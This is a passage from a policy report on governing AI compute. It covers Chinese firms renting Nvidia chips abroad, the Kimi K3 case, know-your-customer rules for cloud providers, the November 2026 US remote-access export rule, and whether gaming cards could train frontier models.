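Ownership has become more concentrated as the total has grown. The five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, though this excludes smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States.

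Not all of this compute can be rented. Google uses its chips for its own AI lab and for products such as search, as well as for cloud customers, and Epoch does not know which use takes the most. King estimated that about 9 million H100-equivalents were left for the rest of the market after subtracting the chips of companies with no cloud business, chips sold to China and the capacity that the leading American labs use. That figure overstates what a newcomer could rent, since nearly all of those chips presumably had customers already.

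This concentration makes rented compute easier to supervise, because a government could reach most of the world's AI compute through five companies under US jurisdiction. But the company that owns a chip may be two contracts away from the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out again. Meta, which owns a very large fleet of chips, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. The remaining 29% is still several million H100-equivalents, spread over many smaller owners in many countries.

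### Chinese developers' rentals abroad

The strongest real-world case for premise 2 comes from China. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that they were barred from buying. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them.

In December 2025 the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, so if they are all in one cluster, Tencent could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP on them in under three months. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia were far too few to train a frontier model, but that doesn't apply to a contract the size of Tencent's.

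Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across the region and sold the computing time to large Chinese technology companies.

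*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group founded by Konstantin Pilz, that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States. The centre attributes most of that to ByteDance, with the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, within a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may have nothing to do with training, because ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

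Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the truth is near the bottom of that range. The low figure is the sum of what journalists and companies have reported, while the high one assumes that Chinese companies rent everything King found on offer. Even 670,000 would raise the compute available to Chinese companies by more than 60%. That is close to the number thought to have been smuggled into China through 2025, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

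The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to check such totals in two ways. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China as a whole. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a second analyst estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure depends heavily on an assumption. The analyst calculated a minimum of 558,000 and divided it by the share of Chinese chips that are busy at any moment, assumed to be 20%. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

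### Kimi K3

The rental question became urgent in Washington because of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

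Within a week Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the accusation. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training the model on an American model's outputs. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

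The two hardware claims differ legally, because buying the servers would have broken US export rules, while using the chips in Thailand was legal at the time. Stanciuc notes that the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security had no clear power to stop Chinese firms from renting chips when it began listing the countries where they did so.

Later reports added detail about Moonshot but little about how it trained K3. In November Bloomberg obtained financing documents for a rental deal that Moonshot had apparently signed in August (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The deal covered 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for $64.8 million, about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor.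 Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot says that the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin.

Even if the documents are genuine, these servers can't have trained Kimi K3, which came out the month before the deal. They are also too few to matter much. At eight chips per server, the 256 B300s could do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which might be useful for experiments, adjusting a model or serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot was also looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres, mainly to run its models, though it asked about training clusters as well.

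The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, and a senior American official has said that the company had access to top Nvidia chips in Thailand. How many chips there were, who provided them and how much of the training they did is not public, and the model's size alone isn't enough to work this out. Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese developers can get enough compute to train a strong model, but only suggestive evidence that Moonshot did so by renting abroad.

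### What the providers knew

Premise 2 is that a developer can rent frontier-scale compute without anyone identifying or refusing it. In the best-documented Chinese cases, nobody refused the customers, but their identities were not hidden. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are among the best-known companies in the world, and a Japanese provider that signed a $1.2 billion contract must have known who its customer was. Providers served them because the law allowed it, so these cases are poor evidence of what would happen if the law prohibited such rentals.

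Governments knew much less than cloud providers did about who was renting compute. King found no sign that cloud companies were telling the US government how much they rented to Chinese customers, and the companies may not have kept count. The official review began only in late July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out. Outside estimates of the total rented to Chinese customers still differ by a factor of 13.

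Middlemen widen that gap. An exporter in the United States would have seen a Singapore-based company as the buyer of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, because the Chinese users appeared only in the next contract. If the Qingyang documents are accurate, the chain there passed through a drinks seller and a drone distributor before reaching an AI lab. But long chains also create paperwork. Moonshot's name was in the file because Lingmeixin had used its contract with Moonshot as part of the security when it borrowed $30 million from a Beijing bank to buy the servers.

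Of the companies in these cases, INF Tech comes closest to the small, obscure developer that critics of compute governance have in mind. Few people outside Shanghai had heard of it, but it rented enough chips for a training run close to the size of GPT-4's. This suggests that renting is a realistic option for a little-known company at around 10^25 FLOP, at least where no rule forbids it. At 10^26 FLOP and above, the known renters are all very large companies or famous labs, with the possible exception of Moonshot.

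## What rules on rented compute can see and stop

Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that rented compute is easier to control than owned chips, because the customer never possesses the hardware. Once a company has exported a chip, nobody can recall it or control how the buyer uses it, and the buyer can combine it with other chips. A cloud provider supplies computing power by the hour and can reduce it or cut it off at any time. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, so a government can set a limit on use and change it later.

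*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Egan, Heim and six others, compares compute providers to airlines and banks. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks keep records and report suspicious payments. A compute provider could do all of this with its AI customers, and could also refuse to start a very large training run until the customer proves it has notified the government.

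Cutting off a customer stops further computing, but it works well only if the provider notices a problem early. The customer can copy the model's weights to its own storage during training, and the cutoff doesn't affect those copies. If the provider becomes suspicious only in the tenth week of a twelve-week run, the customer can leave with a nearly finished model and look for another provider.

### What a provider can see

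Providers already collect a lot of information, mostly to bill customers and keep the machines running. This table is based on the survey of provider data in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

| Information | Examples | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
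| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| Measurements inside each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Yes, but the work probably runs less efficiently |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | The provider normally cannot see it |

The billing records are the most useful because a provider can use them to work out the most compute a customer could have put into one model. The true figure may be much lower, since the customer may have left the chips idle or trained ten small models instead of one large one. But the upper limit lets a provider ignore almost all its customers, because very few rent enough to train anything near the frontier.

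Identity is harder to establish because customers can lie about it. Egan and Heim suggest that providers ask large customers for proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of the ultimate owner, as banks do with companies. Their proposed warning signs include money from an unclear source and requests for far more compute than the best current models take.

Providers cannot tell from these records what a model is for. A run on biological data and a run on novels may draw the same power and send the same traffic between servers. Providers' terms generally stop them from looking at customers' code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses chip features to make looking technically impossible. The same features might eventually help a regulator by letting a customer prove one fact about a run, such as which dataset it used, while keeping the rest secret.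 When *Governing Through the Cloud* came out in 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

### Telling training from other work

A customer with 10,000 chips might be training a model or serving one to the public. During pretraining, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular ways and have little contact with the outside internet. A provider could look for that pattern with simple rules, or train a small model to recognise it.

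The published tests are encouraging but limited. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre could tell which of ten model designs a job used, with up to 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results on other kinds of heavy computing, some from power draw alone. But recognising a model's design is a different task from spotting a hidden frontier run. The researchers had also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so the data was tidier than a commercial provider's would be.

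Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers and five of them are secretly training frontier models. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would probably catch all five, but it would also flag about 50 innocent customers. The provider could investigate 55 customers, but it couldn't report them all to a regulator as suspected lawbreakers.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to detect because many of the chips are generating attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as answering users' questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* rated detection as likely feasible for large-scale pretraining and for serving models, but warned that the patterns of these workloads would shift as training methods changed. Developers have since moved a good deal of their compute into reinforcement learning, so a detector built for pretraining would miss more of the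 work that goes into a frontier model.

Besides using a classifier, a provider can ask customers to declare what they are doing and check whether its records fit. A company that says it is running a chatbot on 10,000 chips should receive a great many outside requests, and providers meter that traffic. Customers can fake the traffic or make a training run look irregular, but disguise usually wastes computing time. If it made a run of 10^26 FLOP take a fifth longer, it would add nearly $40 million to the cost at the October 2026 transaction price, which a government could afford but most start-ups could not.

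### Customer checks that never took effect

The United States tried for years to make cloud companies identify their customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the idea to AI. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of the largest clusters would have to tell the government where those clusters were.

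In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who had nothing to do with AI. A federal advisory committee had already criticised this broad approach as ineffective against hackers and bad for privacy and American competitiveness. The rule's AI provisions left out domestic customers and did not require providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused.

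The draft was still unfinished when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. California's legislature had gone further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who bought enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

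In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a customer check of this kind, but for data centres in China. One condition for licensing some chip exports to China is that the final recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The 2024 draft would have given American cloud companies much the same duty.

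### Why renting was not an export

Chinese rentals were legal because of an old interpretation of the word "export". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this interpretation, letting a foreigner use a machine remotely was not an export, provided that the foreigner could not download controlled software or technology.

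The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as it already can the shipping of products abroad. BIS could then require a licence to use a chip remotely even if the chip never left the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, having passed an earlier version in 2024.

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 works less directly, by controlling the chips that go into a foreign data centre according to who will use them there.

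### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an "interim final" rule, meaning that it took effect at once, although the agency will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

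A company needs a licence under the rule when all of the following are true:

- It is exporting advanced AI chips, sending them on from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within a foreign country.
- It knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute, directly or indirectly, to certain foreign companies. In US export law, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.
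- Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

BIS decides each licence application case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. It covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, whatever the owner's nationality. It also covers later changes of use, so a Japanese data centre that bought its chips for Japanese customers needs a licence before it starts providing that much compute to a Chinese customer. Putting an American chip inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the rule removes the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts, according to Morrison Foerster.

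"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip capacity that BIS already used in its export controls. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across such sites.

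Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This provision covers the long contracts that Chinese companies signed in Southeast Asia. A data centre that already has all its chips could keep running them, but it would risk losing access to the next generation. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments could be challenged.

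The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports.

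There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product a person sees next. The exception is hard to apply because a company such as ByteDance trains both recommender systems and chatbots, and both can run on the same kind of chip. A data centre therefore has to find out what kind of work its customer is doing, which is the information providers have the most trouble verifying.

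### What the threshold amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it has:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. For Nvidia's newer B200, the figure is a little over 300 chips.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training with eight-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could roughly double the annual figure. The chip's TPP would not change, because TPP is calculated by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number.

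The threshold is low compared with the rentals that worried Washington. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s are more than 40 times the limit if they are all at one site or at linked sites. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,500 H100s, about 43 times the limit. The same run would take more than ten years on 760 H100s, which is about the limit.

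A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can still do useful work. In 90 days it could use about twice as much compute as it took to train DeepSeek-V2. It could also fine-tune an existing open-weight model or test ideas for a larger run in China. Better training methods will let it do more with the same 760 chips each year, unless BIS lowers the limit.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas the EU's and California's limits apply to the total compute that goes into a model. The difference matters because a developer can split a run over time as well as across locations. It can train for a month with one provider, then copy the weights and continue with another, which requires no advance in networking. If each provider reported only customers whose total passed 10^26 FLOP, such a developer might never be reported. *Governing Through the Cloud*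 therefore recommends that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. Switching providers doesn't get a developer around a limit on the rate, because a run that stays under the limit with each provider is just as slow as it would be with one. But a limit on the rate alone does nothing about a developer who keeps 760 chips busy for two years.

### Ways round the rules

A Chinese company could rent just under 760 H100s at each of 43 data centres run by different providers and try to train one model across them. Premise 4 covers whether that would work technically. It is unclear whether a customer's own software could make unrelated data centres "linked" under the rule. Morrison Foerster lists how the rule adds up capacity among the main points for the industry to raise with BIS.

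One company can easily notice a run spread over its own sites, but 43 companies would have to compare records to notice one split among them. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about suspicious customers, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict this. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that splitting is less of a problem, because if the threshold is just above the best existing models and the next generation takes ten times as much compute, an evader would need more than ten large providers. That argument is weaker now than in 2024, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 760 chips doesn't depend on that argument, because even a run of 10^26 FLOP would need dozens of sites.

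Banks have dealt with the same trick for decades. After the United States required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began to break large sums into smaller ones, and Congress eventually made the splitting itself a crime. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the government then fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, both reports and attempts at evasion rose sharply.

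The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether a customer has direct or indirect owners in a listed country. That should catch an ordinary subsidiary, but it is less likely to catch a shell company in Singapore or Dubai with a local owner on paper and a Chinese backer who appears in no register. American law doesn't do much to help find such backers. Companies registered in the United States were supposed to start declaring their true owners to the Treasury in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that AI is making convincing false documents easier to produce.

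A shell company that passes an identity check still needs hundreds of millions of dollars to rent 32,500 chips, and a provider willing to believe that an unknown firm has a use for them. For an order that size, the provider could apply the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer, at little cost compared with the contract. A shell company that wants 1,000 chips is far more plausible and can hide among many more honest customers of that size.

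The November rule applies to chips abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in the United States. Rogelberg reports that these rentals are legal and that the rule does not restrict them. Even the lowest estimate of ByteDance's American rentals, 10,000 top Blackwell chips, is about 30 times the number that would need a licence abroad.

This gap exists because the rules regulate exports, and closing it would probably take a law such as the Remote Access Security Act. American officials can monitor rentals inside the United States more easily than rentals abroad, which Tan suggests is why Chinese companies mostly prefer to rent in third countries. But the government may not be making much use of that advantage as long as American providers have no duty to count these customers.

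BIS has power over a Malaysian data centre because its owner wants American chips. It has much less over one that runs on Chinese chips, or one whose owner already bought smuggled Nvidia hardware and doesn't expect to buy legally again. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a "club" in which countries get advanced chips only if they supervise their compute providers. The five-country licence requirement and the threats against tolerant governments are steps towards this, but BIS designed them to keep chips from Chinese companies, and they don't require any country to supervise AI training in general.

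The largest gap for premise 2 is customers from countries the November rule doesn't restrict. The rule sorts customers by where they are headquartered, and the purpose of the training matters only for the recommender exception. A company from Canada, India or Texas can rent 32,500 H100s in Japan without a licence and train whatever it likes. The rule therefore makes premise 2 false for a Chinese company that openly rents frontier-scale compute abroad without a licence, but leaves it about as true as before for a reckless developer headquartered in a friendly country. That developer's provider will very likely learn who it is, but the rule gives the provider no reason to refuse.

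That is a gap in what the law requires. The provider in Japan can see the same billing records for a Canadian customer as for a Chinese one, and it can cut off either customer. A safety rule based on the amount of compute used, regardless of the customer's nationality, could use the same records. SB 1047 would have created such a rule for California.

### Cost, privacy and lost business

Checking customers can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including about $41 billion in the United States. They expect a scheme for compute to cost far less because it would cover only a few large customers and a few providers who already hold most of the necessary information. They proposed an initial threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

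The November threshold is lower and will affect more providers, including small ones. But renting 760 H100s costs about $18 million a year at the October transaction price, so a provider with a customer of that size can afford a few days of a lawyer's time. The cost is harder to justify for a small data centre that has to investigate many modest customers in case their use adds up to more than the limit.

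Privacy is a more serious objection. AI developers guard their methods closely and would object to any scheme that let a cloud company read their code. The schemes in both papers avoid this by using billing records and measurements of the machines, though *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that detailed measurements could expose something about a customer's data. Foreign customers also worry that reports to the Commerce Department might end up with American intelligence agencies. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. One proposed remedy is for a provider to report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with Washington.

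Identifying the few dozen companies that rent tens of thousands of chips should not greatly threaten anyone's privacy. The 2024 draft was much harder to defend, because it would have covered every foreigner who rented a small web server.

In 2023, Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud access, mainly because of lost business. They feared that Chinese customers would spend their money elsewhere and that China would put all its effort into its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also defended remote access in December 2026, calling it "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, takes the opposite view. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the November rule as protecting America's lead in AI.

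Providers probably stand to lose less in 2026 than they would have in 2023, because chips are so scarce that a data centre that loses a Chinese customer has a good chance of replacing it. Operators in Southeast Asia that built for Chinese customers on long contracts are the most exposed, because they would have to find new tenants for whole buildings at once.

Washington may lose some control if Chinese developers stop renting, even if providers lose little money. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on a provider that can count its chip-hours and cut it off. If the same developer moves its work to Huawei chips in China, it will probably have less compute for some years, but no American official will be able to see how much it uses or turn it off. Case-by-case licensing lets BIS keep some of these customers on rented machines, under conditions. The value of this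 will depend on which applications BIS approves and whether it makes providers report what they see.

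## What consumer graphics cards can and cannot train

A developer who wants to avoid cloud providers could buy gaming cards from ordinary shops. Premise 3 is that these cards can replace data-centre chips.

### A gaming card next to a data-centre chip

The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's strongest gaming card, and it will have no successor before next year, according to a rumour in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch*. This table compares it with the H100 and with Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. The RTX 5090's figures come from an Nvidia technical paper, and Rubin's come from Nvidia's published specifications for its server racks.

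| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 16-bit training (trillion FLOP/s) | 209.5 | 989 | 4,000 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.8 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link to neighbouring chips | about 0.13 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Power | 575 W | 700 W | about 2,500 W, with its share of the site |

The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, the connection Nvidia builds into its data-centre chips, so cards in the same computer have to exchange data through the ordinary expansion slots, which are slower.

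Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which is 16 times the speed in the table. That figure is for four-bit numbers and assumes that the card can skip half of them because they are zeros. In 16-bit training, developers commonly add up the results in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up, and Nvidia describes this as the mode for training. In eight-bit arithmetic, Rubin is about 42 times as fast as the card.

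The RTX 5090 has lost its price advantage over data-centre hardware. At its launch price of $1,999, it offered about 105 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000. But in November 2026, TechRadar's *Have Lenovo and HP run out of RTX 5090 desktops?* found it out of stock at several American retailers and on sale at Amazon for $7,679.80, or 27 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000. Complete computers with the card started at about $9,000, which lowers the figure to 23 trillion. The tower in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online* is a complete computer with a data-centre chip. If that chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, like other Blackwell chips, the tower offers about 25 trillion FLOP/s per $1,000.

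Speed per dollar overstated the RTX 5090's value for training even at the launch price. The measure leaves out electricity, and the card does only about a quarter as much work per watt as an H100. It also assumes the chip is always busy, which is only possible if the model fits in its memory and data from other chips arrives on time.

### The memory limit

A chip has to store much more than a model's weights during training. Ordinary methods take about 16 bytes for each parameter:

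- 2 bytes for the weight itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which says how the weight should change
- 4 bytes for a more exact copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the usual training algorithm, Adam, uses to decide how big each change should be

At 16 bytes per parameter, a single card with 32 GB of memory has room for 2 billion parameters. The real limit is lower because the memory must also hold the intermediate results of the chip's calculations.

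Training a model with 70 billion parameters requires 1,120 GB of memory, which takes 35 RTX 5090s, 14 H100s or four Rubin chips. The 35 RTX 5090s could hold the model, but at 30% utilisation they would need more than 90 years to train it on 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 RTX 5090s just to hold one copy for training.

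Developers can reduce the memory that training needs by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This means making each prediction twice. Prediction accounts for about two of the six operations per parameter, so repeating it adds a third to the work.

Users can also keep most of the training state in the computer's ordinary memory and move it to the card one layer at a time. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that this lets small devices train large models, since a single layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up only about 2 GB. But the expansion slot carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, and the card's own memory is 28 times as fast. Unless the card has a lot of work to do on each layer, it will spend much of its time waiting for data. Long, whose company Pluralis wants to train models on the public's machines, concedes that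 many small devices may do less work per watt than a few large ones.

Some home computers have more memory than consumer graphics cards. Long points to Apple's M3 Max, which has up to 128 GB, enough to hold the training state of a model with 8 billion parameters, but that memory is less than a quarter as fast as the RTX 5090's.

A more radical option is to change the training method so that no machine needs the whole model. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divide a model into blocks of a few layers and give each block its own training target, so a machine can train one block alone. Their small test model had a prediction error about 3% higher than that of a conventionally trained model. They report that one machine needs about 0.2 GB for the training algorithm's data, compared with more than 100 GB for a full model. However, the test model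 had only three blocks, so its total should be well under 1 GB, and the larger figure seems to describe a much bigger model. They also ran their tests on data-centre chips. The method may work for large models on gaming cards, but these results don't show that.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

People who claim that AI needs only "commodity hardware" often mix up training a model from scratch, fine-tuning a finished one (training it a little further to change how it behaves) and running one. These tasks require very different hardware, as this table shows for a model with 70 billion parameters.

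| Task | Memory | RTX 5090s needed to hold the model | Speed on those cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on 15.6 trillion tokens | 1,120 GB | 35 | More than 90 years |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, with an adapter | Somewhat over 35 GB | 2 | About four days |
| Running, with weights cut to four bits | 35 GB | 2 | At most about 50 tokens a second |

Fine-tuning every weight takes as much memory as training from scratch. To avoid this, a developer can compress the original weights to four bits each, leave them unchanged, and train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modify the model's output. Fine-tuning also takes much less time than training from scratch, because the model has already learned language and most of its knowledge from trillions of tokens that somebody else paid to process.

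Running the model takes even less computing. To produce each token, the cards have to read all 35 GB of weights. An RTX 5090's memory can deliver that about 50 times a second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

Restricting large clusters therefore does little to stop people from fine-tuning or running open-weight models at home. Long lists changing the "safety profile" that the original developer gave a model as one use of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning at home requires a model that someone else has already trained, so it isn't evidence that gaming cards can train a frontier model.

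### What people have trained from scratch

One RTX 5090 at 30% utilisation does about 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, following the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. A model of that size is also roughly the largest whose training state fits in the card's memory. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 640 of these cards three months.

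The models that individuals and small teams have trained are at or below this scale. In 2022, Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein trained a language model from scratch on a single gaming card in one day, and it performed nearly as well as BERT, a small Google model from 2018. The largest model that Long cites as trained over ordinary internet connections has 1.3 billion parameters. Hobbyists and students can learn a great deal from models like these, and researchers can test ideas on them, but the models are nowhere near the frontier. One card running for 90 days performs about a 200,000th of 10^26 FLOP.

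### Export rules for gaming cards

US export rules cover the strongest gaming cards, but more loosely than data-centre chips. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the control on AI chips to cover consumer cards with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates TPP from a chip's fastest mode, which gives the RTX 5090 about 6,700. The next card down, the RTX 5080, has about 3,600 and is exempt.

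An exporter could still send a card like the RTX 5090 to China without a full licence, at least under the 2024 rules. BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out an exception for controlled chips other than the most powerful ones designed or marketed for data centres. The exporter has to notify BIS before using it for China and provide documents showing whether the chip is meant for data centres or consumers. BIS allows only one end user per notice and returns any notice that involves a distributor, so an exporter could use the exception to supply one known buyer but not to stock Chinese shops.

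Premise 3's phrase "which nobody registers" is therefore accurate for a card bought in a shop in Ohio but not for one legally exported to China under this exception. Buyers restricted to exempt cards can partly offset the control by buying more of them. An RTX 5080 is a little over half as fast as an RTX 5090 in training, so about twice as many make up the speed, although each has only 16 GB of memory.

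### A frontier run on gaming cards

A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take:

10^26 ÷ (209.5 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 205,000 cards

This assumes 30% utilisation, compared with 40% for the H100 figures, because the cards have slower links. Even 30% is generous for cards without a fast network between them.

At the launch price, 205,000 cards would cost about $410 million. At Amazon's November price, they would cost nearly $1.6 billion, not including the computers to put them in. Renting H100s for the same run would cost about $192 million at the October 2026 transaction price. Buyers would own the cards afterwards and avoid signing a contract with a provider, but they would spend much more than if they rented.

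*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) puts 2025 graphics card sales at 44.8 million, so the 205,000 needed for the run are less than half a percent of a year's supply. Most of the cards sold are much weaker than an RTX 5090, though. It was the least common RTX 50 card in a 2025 survey of users of the games store Steam, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Entire GeForce RTX 50 Family Now Showing Up In Steam Hardware*. If one in a hundred cards sold were an RTX 5090, the run would take nearly half a year's production of that model.

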